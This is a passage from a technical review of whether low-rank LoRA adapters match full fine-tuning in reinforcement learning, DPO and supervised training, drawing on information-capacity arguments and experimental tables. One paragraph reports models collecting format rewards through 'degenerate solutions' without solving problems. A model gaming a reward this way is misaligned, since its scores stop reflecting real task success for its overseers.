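Thinking Machines took its storage estimate of 2 bits per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on synthetic datasets that contain a known amount of information. The estimate is the most a network can hold after very long training. It doesn't show how quickly a network learns, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure adapters.

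*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured adapters' storage directly by training them to memorise sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence contained exactly 704 bits and no pattern that would allow a shorter encoding. If the trained model needed only 300 bits to encode a sequence, the adapter had stored the other 404.

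On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the 320,000-bit limit for the mathematics run, so the premise that the adapter has enough storage looks safe for that run.

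It is less certain that adapters on the attention matrices alone, which Sun et al. and Sidahmed et al. used in their RLHF experiments, have enough capacity. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, Tan et al. found that attention adapters stored 0.53 bits per parameter, while feed-forward adapters of about the same size stored 2.27. The attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow that gap.

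Training can also fail to find a solution that an adapter has room to store. Tan and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on the same model stored 54% of the information in 3,200 random sequences, but nothing measurable when they doubled the number of sequences. Their measure ignores a sequence until the model encodes it in fewer than 704 bits, so the adapter may have learned a little about each. Reinforcement learning can fail in a similar way. In *Structure Over Scale*, a rank-1 adapter scored 79.29% on hard mathematics problems, while adapters of rank 128 and 256 collapsed to 4.7% and 2.3%, in single runs. The larger adapters had more storage, so they failed because of optimisation.

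### From rewards to preference pairs

Thinking Machines made its argument about policy gradients and did not apply it to DPO, but it extends easily. Each preference pair has one binary label, which supplies at most one bit about the annotators' preferences. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model trained on about 200,000 pairs, so its labels supplied at most about 200,000 bits.

A similar limit applies to RLHF. The policy learns about the annotators' preferences only through a reward model trained on their comparison labels. Given the prompts and responses, the number of comparisons therefore limits what the policy can learn about those preferences, however many episodes follow. This holds even though a reward model's score can take many values and so may contain more than one bit.

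For DPO, however, counting labels leaves out most of the training signal. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why. Call the two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let the label $s$ be $+1$ if the annotator prefers $y_1$ and $-1$ otherwise. With the probability ratio $\rho(y)$ from the DPO loss, define

$$h = \beta\log\rho(y_1) - \beta\log\rho(y_2), \qquad D = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2|x)$$

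The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(sh)$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $h$ is $\beta D$, and a step that lowers the loss moves the weights along

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \beta\, s\,\sigma(-sh)\, D$$

The prompt, the two texts and the current model determine the direction $D$, while the label sets the sign of the step and affects its size. At the start of training $h = 0$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the step is $+0.05D$ for one label and $-0.05D$ for the other. If training has moved $h$ to 2, a label that agrees with the sign of $h$ gives a step of $+0.012D$, and one that disagrees gives $-0.088D$.

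With many pairs, the labels also determine which contributions reinforce each other and which cancel. But swapping every label reverses the first gradient step and leaves its singular values unchanged, so training with swapped labels is a useful control for the spectra of full deltas.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses, so their text adds no outside information. Preference datasets, however, often contain responses from people or other models. These can show the model a format, a fact or a style of reasoning that it would rarely have produced, and $D$ passes that information into the weights. If each response has 500 tokens, 200,000 pairs contain 200 million tokens, or very roughly 200 million bits at one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter couldn't memorise that much, but it doesn't have to, because the DPO loss depends only on the margin between two log-ratios.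 The amount it does have to learn could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

The evidence on DPO is mixed. Hounie and colleagues trained a 4,000-parameter adapter that matched rank-1 LoRA on their preference pairs, which suggests that learning those pairs took little storage. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), however, DPO results on a sentiment task appeared to improve steadily with adapter rank, and a summarisation task showed a very slight trend in the same direction. Each pair still had one label, so the number of labels alone would not predict an improvement. The extra rank may have helped the model learn from the texts, or it may have changed the effective step size.

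### Few bits can produce a high-rank update

The one-bit limit applies to the information an update carries about the reward, not to the update's rank. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is a rank-1 matrix, the product of one column vector and one row vector. An episode with 1,000 tokens sums 1,000 of these matrices, so its update can have a rank of up to 1,000 even though the reward supplied a single bit. In DPO, the tokens of both responses contribute to $D$ in the same way.

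A full-rank weight change can contain almost no information. For example, adding a fixed random matrix, known in advance, to the weights for "yes" and subtracting it for "no" gives a full-rank change that conveys one bit. Conversely, a rank-1 change to a 4096 by 4096 matrix has more than 8,000 adjustable numbers and could store thousands of bits.

The capacity argument is therefore consistent with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that full fine-tuning produces weight changes of almost full rank. Those changes depend on the prompts and the random wording of every sampled response, as well as on the rewards. The argument implies only that encoding the reward information would not require the extra directions, which may still be useful.

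Any set of 3 million trainable numbers passes the same storage test as a low-rank adapter of that size, including 3 million scattered entries of the original matrices or an adapter on a few badly chosen layers. Counting parameters measures how much an adapter can store, not whether it can make the right change, so it cannot explain why the choice of matrices mattered more than the rank in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

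### How loose the limit is

An adapter can succeed even when it is much smaller than the limit suggests. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) developed TinyLoRA in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It keeps a few directions of each original weight matrix fixed and trains only a short list of numbers that determine how to recombine them. Many matrices can share the same list, so the adapter can shrink to a single trainable number.

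Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% while changing only 13 parameters of 16 bits each. The run used 7,500 problems, four responses per problem and three passes, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, one per response. The 13 parameters take up 208 bits, so this maximum is more than 400 times the storage that the improvement required.

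How much the model learned is less clear. Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K in their experiments on harder problems, so the test set-up has a large effect on the starting score. Some of the gain may come from learning to write longer answers or to format them as expected. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style. All the tasks were mathematical. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well.

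Supervised training did much worse with the same number of parameters, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the signal. Over many sampled responses, features that affect the reward keep pushing the weights in the same direction, and irrelevant features average out. A supervised example doesn't mark which of its tokens matter, so the model has to learn them all.

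*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, similarly argues that a reward supplies few bits, but all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in text has little to do with it. The argument applies only when the pretrained model is already close to the desired behaviour. Learning a language from scratch, for example, would take far more bits than rewards could supply.

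These results change what the capacity argument can explain. The information in the training signal limits what the model can learn, but the adapter only has to store a solution that works. If that solution can be described in few bits, a small adapter is enough, however much information the signal contains.

### Whether denser rewards need a higher rank

If the amount of information in the signal determined the required rank, richer feedback should need larger adapters. A process reward scores each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. On-policy distillation gives even more detailed feedback, because a stronger teacher model scores every token of the student model's response by how likely the teacher would have been to write it.

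In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a solo project for a 2026 Stanford course, Gernitis compared all three kinds of feedback. He trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using five adapter ranks and full fine-tuning, with three seeds each. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

| Feedback | Rank 1 (%) | Rank 16 (%) | Rank 256 (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
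|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 55.0 | 52.7 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Each step, best checkpoint | 46.7 | 45.7 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Each token, from a teacher | 42.7 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

The required rank did not visibly rise with the density of the feedback, but the experiment was too small to support Gernitis's conclusion that the capacity hypothesis was false. Each run had 100 steps of 16 episodes, so the final-answer rewards supplied at most 1,600 bits. A rank-1 adapter on this model has roughly a million parameters and could store about 2 million bits. The teacher scored at most 2.5 million tokens, many of them easy to predict, so even the densest feedback may not have filled the smallest adapter.

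The test set had only 100 problems, so the error is about 5 percentage points. Full fine-tuning with the teacher gained 4.5 points, which is within that error.

The step-by-step runs all later collapsed to around zero, with adapters and with full fine-tuning, and a larger adapter did not prevent it. The denser feedback caused problems because the algorithm summed the rewards over many short steps, which made the advantages about nine times as variable as in the stable runs with a teacher. The models learned to keep adding steps until they ran out of space for an answer.

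In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) provide better evidence that dense feedback can work with very little storage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter teacher with reinforcement learning and a rank-64 adapter, then used on-policy distillation to train a TinyLoRA student. The student's reward on mathematics was about 10% higher than that of a TinyLoRA model trained directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps.

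After further compression, the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy on four kinds of task. They kept a smaller share of the improvement, because the original model could already solve some of the problems. Zhu and colleagues used the size of the compressed updates to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy on new problems. The size of the penalty in that calculation implies updates of only several thousand bits, whereas a rank-1 LoRA adapter can store millions.

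Dense feedback therefore does not seem to be why supervised learning fails in a tiny adapter. A more likely reason is that supervised learning trains the model on responses it did not write, whereas in distillation, as in reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own. The results in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* fit this explanation. A rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% on competition mathematics after large-scale supervised training, but by 6% after on-policy distillation. The remaining gap could be left over from the supervised stage. If this explanation is right, DPO on other models' responses may need more capacity than one would estimate from its labels, and DPO on the model's own responses may need less.

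The strongest test controlled how much information there was to learn. Tan and colleagues planted random secret codes in the training data and trained the same rank-4 adapter with either supervised training or GRPO. A two-digit code contains 6.6 bits and an eight-digit code 26.4. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none of the information in either, even though the supervised results show that the adapter had room.

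The one-bit argument completely explains the failure on the eight-digit codes. The model never guessed one correctly, so every reward was zero and the rewards conveyed no information about the code. The argument explains the two-digit codes less well. The model guessed one of them correctly 10 times in 1,536 attempts, and the entropy formula would allow those rewards to convey roughly 87 bits, many times what the code contains. Yet the number of bits the model needed to encode that code fell by only 0.48. The adapter had space for the available information, but the gradient steps barely used it.

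## Low-rank adapters in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Tan and colleagues used secret codes to show that an adapter can have enough capacity to store the reward information and still not learn it. Only direct comparisons with full fine-tuning can therefore settle whether small adapters are good enough for RLVR. The most careful comparison found no drop in performance even at rank 1. In later experiments, some adapters scored a few points below full fine-tuning and others ruined the model, but the worst failures had little to do with the rank being too small.

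### The Thinking Machines experiments

Thinking Machines trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. It used a basic policy gradient algorithm that, like GRPO, subtracted the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. A correction factor accounted for small differences between the model being trained and the copy that generated the answers. The team chose Llama because the Qwen models' pretraining data already improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds.

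The team swept the learning rate separately for full fine-tuning and for each adapter, and held the rate constant within each run. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 across all its experiments, including supervised ones. On both datasets, adapters with ranks as low as 1 reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning. The adapters' best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and they performed well over a wider range of rates.

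These sweeps meet the main requirement for a fair test, which the RLHF and DPO comparisons did not document meeting. However, the team says the match holds within the noise of reinforcement learning without quantifying that noise, so the closeness of the match is uncertain. Picking the best run from a sweep also slightly favours the method with the wider peak, since more of its runs could score highest by chance.

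A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 problems generally harder than those in MATH. With the best learning rate for each setting, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves. Results were also similar on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition. In every case the model began to reason at greater length, backtrack and check its own work.

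To save time, the team capped responses at 8,192 tokens in both training and evaluation, and it acknowledges that longer reasoning would score higher. The experiment therefore shows a match only under that cap. If longer reasoning requires a larger or more complicated change to the weights, this experiment would not have revealed the difference.

Adapter placement also mattered in reinforcement learning. On MATH, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, and using both did about as well as feed-forward alone. The rank-1 result is for adapters on every weight matrix, so it doesn't extend to the attention-only adapters common in earlier work.

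Thinking Machines also explains why one learning rate can suit many ranks. If $b_i$ is the $i$-th column of $B$ and $a_i^\top$ the $i$-th row of $A$, the adapter's change is an average of rank-1 pieces:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

All the pieces start from the same random distribution and have the same expected first step, so an average of 256 of them moves as far as an average of 16. In the team's supervised runs, the learning curves for different ranks were so close early in training that the team worried about a bug, but the curves separated later. Not every project uses this scaling. *Tina* (2025), an early project on reinforcement learning with adapters, raised $\alpha$ in proportion to the rank, which keeps the multiplier constant and gives higher ranks larger steps.

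### What the replications cover

Hugging Face repeated the rank-1 test on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Both the adapter and full fine-tuning ran for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The learning rate was 0.00001 for the adapter and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. The average training reward curves of the two methods matched. Hugging Face presents this as a successful reproduction but gives no scores on new problems. According to *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems*, an issue of the newsletter The Kaitchup, the finding "seems to partially hold" for SmolLM3.

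A second replication, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The best learning rate for adapters was again about ten times that for full fine-tuning. The replication limits its claim to a "low data regime", and its supervised runs used only 6,400 examples. Adapters should do best on small datasets, so the replication is a weak check on the DeepMath result.

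### When a higher rank makes training fail

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat trained the same Qwen3-8B base model on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems. They used GRPO with eight responses per problem, one pass through the data and a single learning rate of 0.00001. They held $\alpha$ at 32, as Thinking Machines had done.

| Adapter rank | Accuracy (%) | Entropy-based effective rank of the trained adapter |
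|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 79.3 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 76.2 | 7.1 |
| 32 | 77.3 | 10.2 |
| 64 | 73.1 | 13.8 |
| 128 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 256 | 2.3 | 18.0 |

The effective rank in the last column is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the energy share of direction $i$. It equals 5 if all the energy is split equally among five directions, and less if the split is unequal.

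These results support Thinking Machines' findings at low ranks. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same random seed, slightly below the rank-1 adapter. The collapse at high ranks contradicts those findings, because Thinking Machines saw none at rank 128 with the same base model.

A rank-128 adapter can represent any change that a rank-1 adapter can, so the collapse results from poor optimisation rather than a lack of capacity.

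Kazakov and Javat first suspected noisy updates, because each step used only 64 responses, eight for each of eight problems. But larger batches gave worse results. The rank-64 adapter fell from 73.1% at a batch size of 64 to 8.7% at 128 and 6.0% at 256, and a second seed gave nearly the same numbers. Sampling 16 responses per problem instead of eight raised the rank-256 adapter only to 6.6%.

Larger batches also mean fewer steps in a single pass through the data (674 at a batch size of 64 and 168 at 256). The rank-8 adapter's score fell to 20.3% at the largest batch size, but it was still improving when training ended, so it probably just needed more steps. Adapters of rank 64 and above stayed near the floor throughout training, which looks more like a failure to start learning than a collapse. The scores reported for this batch size equal the final accuracies on the training problems, so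 they may not measure performance on new ones.

The learning-rate schedule may be the best clue to why the two teams disagree. Thinking Machines kept the rate constant without trouble. When Kazakov and Javat tried a constant rate, every method collapsed, so they adopted a schedule that lowers the rate during training. Their set-up was evidently close to unstable even before they changed the rank. They acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the threshold.

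The pattern is still puzzling because both teams divided the adapter's update by its rank $r$. Ranks 8 and 64 should therefore have started learning at about the same pace, but at a batch size of 256 they didn't. The learning rate wasn't extreme either, since Hugging Face used the same one for its adapter.

According to the ICML 2026 abstract of *Structure Over Scale*, the large adapters got stuck because of "degenerate solutions" that earn reward without coherent reasoning. A response earned 0.375 for closing its reasoning section properly and 0.375 for writing anything after it, so a model could collect 0.75 without solving any problems, compared with 1 for a correct answer. But a low-rank adapter could surely learn that habit too, so this does not explain why only the large adapters got stuck.

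### Whether other adapter designs are safer

Kazakov and Javat argue that the structure of an adapter matters more than its rank. They tested two alternatives to LoRA. QuanTA builds the weight change from a network of small arrays, which can produce a high-rank matrix from few trainable numbers. DoRA trains a LoRA adapter but separates each weight matrix column's direction from its length.

DoRA is not really a low-rank method. Write $D$ for the diagonal matrix that rescales the columns, and let $BA$ include the usual multiplier. The new weights are $W' = (W + BA)D$, so the change is

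$$W' - W = BAD + W(D - I)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term has rank at most $r$, but the second can have full rank, because it rescales the columns of the original matrix by different amounts. It is therefore unsurprising that Kazakov and Javat measured a much higher effective rank for DoRA than for LoRA.

The evidence that DoRA is more stable is weak. DoRA was tested only up to rank 64, where it scored 75.0%, but LoRA also worked at rank 64 and failed only at 128. At the largest batch size, rank-16 DoRA scored 22.5%, hardly better than rank-8 LoRA. The evidence for QuanTA is stronger, since it scored 65.8% at that batch size.

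Across three seeds, full fine-tuning averaged 73.2%, DoRA 74.4% and QuanTA 75.1%, with standard deviations between 7.6 and 10.9 points. The ICML abstract claimed that structured adapters "consistently outperform" both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The later version of the paper describes them as "competitive", which fits these results better.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, tested more than a dozen adapter designs on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and skips problems on which every response gets the same reward. The adapters had rank 32 except in tests that varied the rank, and every method used the same learning rate.

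The overall averages that Yin and colleagues report do not equal the means of their six benchmark scores, so the table gives both.

| Method | What it trains | Mean of the six scores (%) | Reported average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | nothing | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 38.8 | 44.9 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | $A$ and $B$ | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | $A$ and $B$ | 37.8 | 43.9 |
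| LoRA, rank 32 | $A$ and $B$ | 36.6 | 42.5 |
| LoRA+ | $A$ and $B$, with a higher learning rate for $B$ | 38.0 | 43.9 |
| DoRA | $A$, $B$ and column lengths | 40.6 | 46.6 |
| LayerNorm tuning | the scales and offsets of normalisation layers | 36.1 | 41.8 |
| IA³ | factors that rescale internal signals | 16.4 | 22.3 |
| MiLoRA | $A$ and $B$, starting from the weakest directions of $W$ | 13.3 | 18.0 |
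| PiSSA | $A$ and $B$, starting from the strongest directions of $W$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that RLVR needs a minimum trainable capacity, which rank-1 LoRA and IA³ lack. IA³ is a poor example because its optimisation failed. An adapter that is merely too small should leave the model's score roughly unchanged, but IA³ cut it by more than half. Optimisation also failed with PiSSA and MiLoRA, which did even worse despite having as many trainable parameters as ordinary rank-32 LoRA.

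The rank-1 result is a more serious challenge to Thinking Machines, because rank-1 LoRA gained nothing over the untrained model. But LayerNorm tuning scored higher with far fewer trainable parameters. (The paper lists rank-1 LoRA at 0.0015% of the model's parameters, but an adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so the figure should be 1/32 of the 1.55% listed for rank 32, or about 0.05%.) If parameter count were the bottleneck, LayerNorm tuning should have done worse.

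The shared learning rate is another likely reason for LoRA's poor results. Thinking Machines found that adapters need a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, but the published LoRA tests tried only the shared rate and lower ones. LoRA+ changes only the learning rate of $B$, yet it closed most of the gap between rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning gained only 2 to 4 points, which left little improvement by which to compare the methods. DoRA's lead over LoRA shrank from about 4 points to 0.2 on a 7-billion-parameter model, for which Yin and colleagues report no full fine-tuning run.

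### Why starting from the model's own directions fails

PiSSA initializes $A$ and $B$ from the strongest singular directions of the original weights and freezes the rest. Yin and colleagues attribute its collapse to a conflict with RLVR, whose updates tend to avoid those directions. MiLoRA starts from the weakest directions, which should have avoided this conflict, but its reward rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, its changes had moved into the strongest directions as well.

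They attribute MiLoRA's collapse to starting values so close to zero that they had no influence, which allowed the gradient to pull the adapter towards the strong directions. This explanation must be incomplete, because the product $BA$ in ordinary LoRA starts at exactly zero and training doesn't collapse.

TinyLoRA is a problem for the explanation of PiSSA. Morris and colleagues, and later Zhu and colleagues, used this form for the weight change:

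$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Here $U$ and $V$ hold the top singular vectors of the original matrix, $\Sigma$ holds the corresponding singular values, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which keeps every possible change within the span of those singular vectors. Reinforcement learning with this adapter still worked well, so this restriction evidently does not by itself prevent effective training.

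Step size is a simpler explanation. Changing $B$ by $\Delta B$ changes the weights by $\Delta B\,A$, so an adapter that starts with larger entries in $A$ takes larger steps at the same learning rate. In PiSSA, those starting entries scale with the model's largest singular values. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work that links the instability of both PiSSA and MiLoRA to this kind of scaling and avoids it with a different starting point. Retuning PiSSA's learning rate would be an easy test of this explanation.

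Other techniques from supervised tuning seem to transfer badly to reinforcement learning. In *Gradient-Based LoRA Rank Allocation Under GRPO*, Sawant gave higher ranks to the layers with larger gradients, which tends to help in supervised fine-tuning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 70.0% on GSM8K, compared with 74.5% when the same number of adapter parameters was spread evenly across layers.

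### Gaps that remain on harder tasks

The experiments with tiny adapters give better evidence of a real capacity limit. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and averaged results over three seeds, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation. Besides the GSM8K test, they trained on 8,523 hard mathematics problems and averaged the results of six benchmarks.

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
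|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All, 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training 196 parameters achieved 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning for the instruction-tuned model but only 29% for the mathematics model, for which even 100,352 parameters achieved only 80%. The mathematics model had more to gain, about 22 points compared with 15, which may be why it needed a larger adapter. Its AIME 2024 score was 30% with the largest adapter and 40% with full fine-tuning, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

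These adapters are all smaller than rank-1 LoRA, so they don't contradict the claim that rank 1 is enough. Morris and colleagues also took their full fine-tuning scores from another paper instead of running full fine-tuning in the same sweep. Still, the scores mostly rise with adapter size, as one would expect if the smaller adapters lacked capacity. On the easier GSM8K, Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% with 13 trained parameters, but they note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

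*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger adapters with a denser training signal. The model reviews a finished attempt and writes itself short advice. It then learns from how likely each token of a new attempt would have been if the prompt had included that advice. With Qwen3-8B, a rank-128 adapter on the attention and feed-forward matrices reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024.

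The adapter scored 1.6 points below full fine-tuning's 73.3%, or about 71.7%. Both started from a model that scored 60.0%, so the adapter achieved about 88% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The gap is about half a problem on a 30-problem test, so the result is not evidence that rank 128 is too small or that adapters match full fine-tuning.

Ordinary LoRA falls short most clearly on logic puzzles. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 problems from a version of Enigmata that covers 35 types of puzzle. On new puzzles, rank-8 LoRA scored 11.8%, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning and 20.6% for QuanTA. LoRA was also behind during training, so its lower score on new puzzles does not come from memorising the training puzzles.

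This could be because a varied task needs more rank, or it could be another effect of the shared protocol. The second explanation remains possible because the experiment used a single seed and the paper reports no other LoRA rank for the puzzles. Testing ranks 1 and 32 with tuned learning rates would help separate the two explanations. If capacity is the limit, rank 8 should do better than rank 1 and worse than rank 32.

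### How an adapter's directions change during training

Liu, Wang and colleagues tracked rank-16 adapters throughout training on GSM8K and MATH. They used eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005. They measured effective rank with the same entropy-based definition as Kazakov and Javat, and also measured how far the adapter's set of directions rotated from an early checkpoint.

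Under GRPO, effective rank fell during training at every learning rate, as the adapters concentrated their energy in fewer directions. Under supervised fine-tuning, it also fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at intermediate rates it began to rise after about 25 steps. Those intermediate rates gave the best scores for the models that benefited from supervised fine-tuning. At low learning rates, GRPO rotated the adapter's output directions much faster than supervised fine-tuning did.

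To find the cause, the team changed one part of the training at a time. They first replaced the human-approved solutions with the model's own correct answers, and the adapters still behaved as they did in supervised fine-tuning. They then subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward, and the adapters began to behave as they did in GRPO. Sampling new answers during training made little further difference.

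Some algebra shows what the subtraction does. Suppose the model writes $n$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $r_i$ and gradients $g_i$. Write $\bar r$ and $\bar g$ for the group averages. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)\,g_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,g_i - n\bar r\,\bar g$$

The subtraction removes the part of the gradient that all the responses share and keeps the contrast between good and bad ones. In a group with mixed results, it changes the weight of the wrong responses from zero to negative.

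Liu, Wang and colleagues explain the effect on the spectrum with a simplified model of two competing forces. Steady progress on the task concentrates energy in a few directions, in proportion to the learning rate, while feedback from gradient noise spreads the energy out, in proportion to the square of the learning rate. Removing the shared gradient weakens the noise feedback relative to the steady progress, so the energy concentrates. It also makes the adapter rotate faster, because the shared gradient had kept successive updates pointing in similar directions.

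This fits some of what Kazakov and Javat measured. Larger batches have less noise, so they should produce more concentrated adapters, and the effective rank of the rank-64 adapter did fall from 13.8 to 8.9 as the batch size rose from 64 to 256. The runs with larger batches also had fewer steps, but if effective rank falls during training, having fewer steps should have left it higher.

The results also help explain why small ranks can be enough, since much of a large adapter's nominal rank goes unused. A rank-1 adapter has to keep all its energy in one direction, but it can still rotate that direction. Concentration is not a warning sign of collapse. It appeared in all the GRPO settings that Liu, Wang and colleagues tested, and Kazakov and Javat's failed rank-256 adapter had a higher effective rank than their working rank-64 adapter.

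All of these spectra come from adapters with a rank limit, so they don't show how many directions an unconstrained weight delta uses.

### Capability-heavy settings without a comparison

Almost all the reasoning comparisons use mathematics, and the training runs are short. Hugging Face trained for 500 steps, Kazakov and Javat for 674 in their main rank sweep, and Yin and colleagues for 1,024 on the model where they also ran full fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Thinking Machines predicted that a low-rank adapter could match R1-Zero's result but did not test this.

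These tests also don't show whether an adapter is still sufficient when a model learns to reason at much greater length. During training, Hugging Face capped responses at 4,096 tokens, Thinking Machines at 8,192, Kazakov and Javat also at 8,192, and Yin and colleagues at 16,384.

There is even less evidence on how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning for agents. Liu, Shi and colleagues also trained models to shop on a simulated website, carry out household tasks in a text environment and fix real software problems, in episodes of 10 to 50 actions. However, they report the comparison only for AIME, and not for these agent tasks, where a difference would be most informative. Yin and colleagues list multi-turn interaction, images, longer training and starting from a base model as future work.

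Training one adapter on mathematics, programming and tool use together would also be a harder test of capacity than training it on any single domain. The closest example covered here is the Enigmata run, in which rank-8 LoRA fell well behind.

Most of the evidence is from models that were already strong at the task. When Kazakov and Javat trained Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus 8B on the hard DeepMath problems, none of the adapters they tried scored above 4%. Correct answers may have been too rare for reinforcement learning to make progress. They ran full fine-tuning only on Qwen, so the experiment can't show whether updating every weight would have helped Llama and Apertus.

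## Large datasets and other conditions under which low-rank adapters lag

Rewards carry so little information that a rank-1 adapter can usually store all of it. Supervised fine-tuning needs more capacity because the model learns from every token of every response, and adapters have clearly fallen behind full fine-tuning there when the dataset is large. An adapter can also lag because it covers the wrong matrices, the batches are too large or its learning rate wasn't tuned, and raising the rank fixes none of these problems.

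### Running out of capacity

Thinking Machines tested the capacity of adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on two supervised datasets, Tulu 3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts 3 for reasoning. Each run made one pass through the data. The team compared runs by loss, which is less noisy than benchmark accuracy. For each rank, it plotted the lowest loss reached at any learning rate by each step, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain a lag.

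With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, the loss fell by about the same amount every time the number of steps doubled. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, but their loss then fell more slowly, and this slowdown began earlier at lower ranks.

The loss of these adapters kept falling, but more slowly. Suppose each doubling of the steps lowers the loss by 0.1 under full fine-tuning, but by only 0.05 for an adapter that has passed step 1,000. Full fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.2 between steps 1,000 and 4,000. The adapter needs four doublings to do the same, so it gets there at step 16,000, four times as late. To match full fine-tuning at step 16,000, it would have to train until step 256,000. The loss must have some floor, since a small adapter can't represent every possible change, but these runs ended before any adapter reached one.

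Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw the same pattern when training a model to write clinical notes. Adapters of most ranks matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size, but those of ranks 1 and 4 began to lag at 30,000 examples, each with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At one bit per output token, the outputs contain about 30 million bits. If the model were the size of Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter could store about 24 million bits at rank 4 and 48 million at rank 8, so the storage estimate would put the threshold in about the right place. This match could be a coincidence, because notes that summarise a long input are probably easier to predict than ordinary text.

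Capacity matters most when the adapter has to memorise. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) trained adapters to answer questions about a set of documents without access to the text, and found that the rank had to roughly double each time the number of documents doubled. The experiment covered only two doublings, 99 documents and one random seed. Higher ranks also needed a lower learning rate, and keeping the old rate caused a problem that could be mistaken for a lack of capacity.

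### Code and mathematics

The best-known evidence against LoRA comes from an older paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on every weight matrix and a separate learning-rate sweep for each method. They compared instruction tuning on question-and-answer pairs with continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They measured accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and on GSM8K.

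| Training | Best score at rank 256 (%) | Best score with full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8 | 49.7 |
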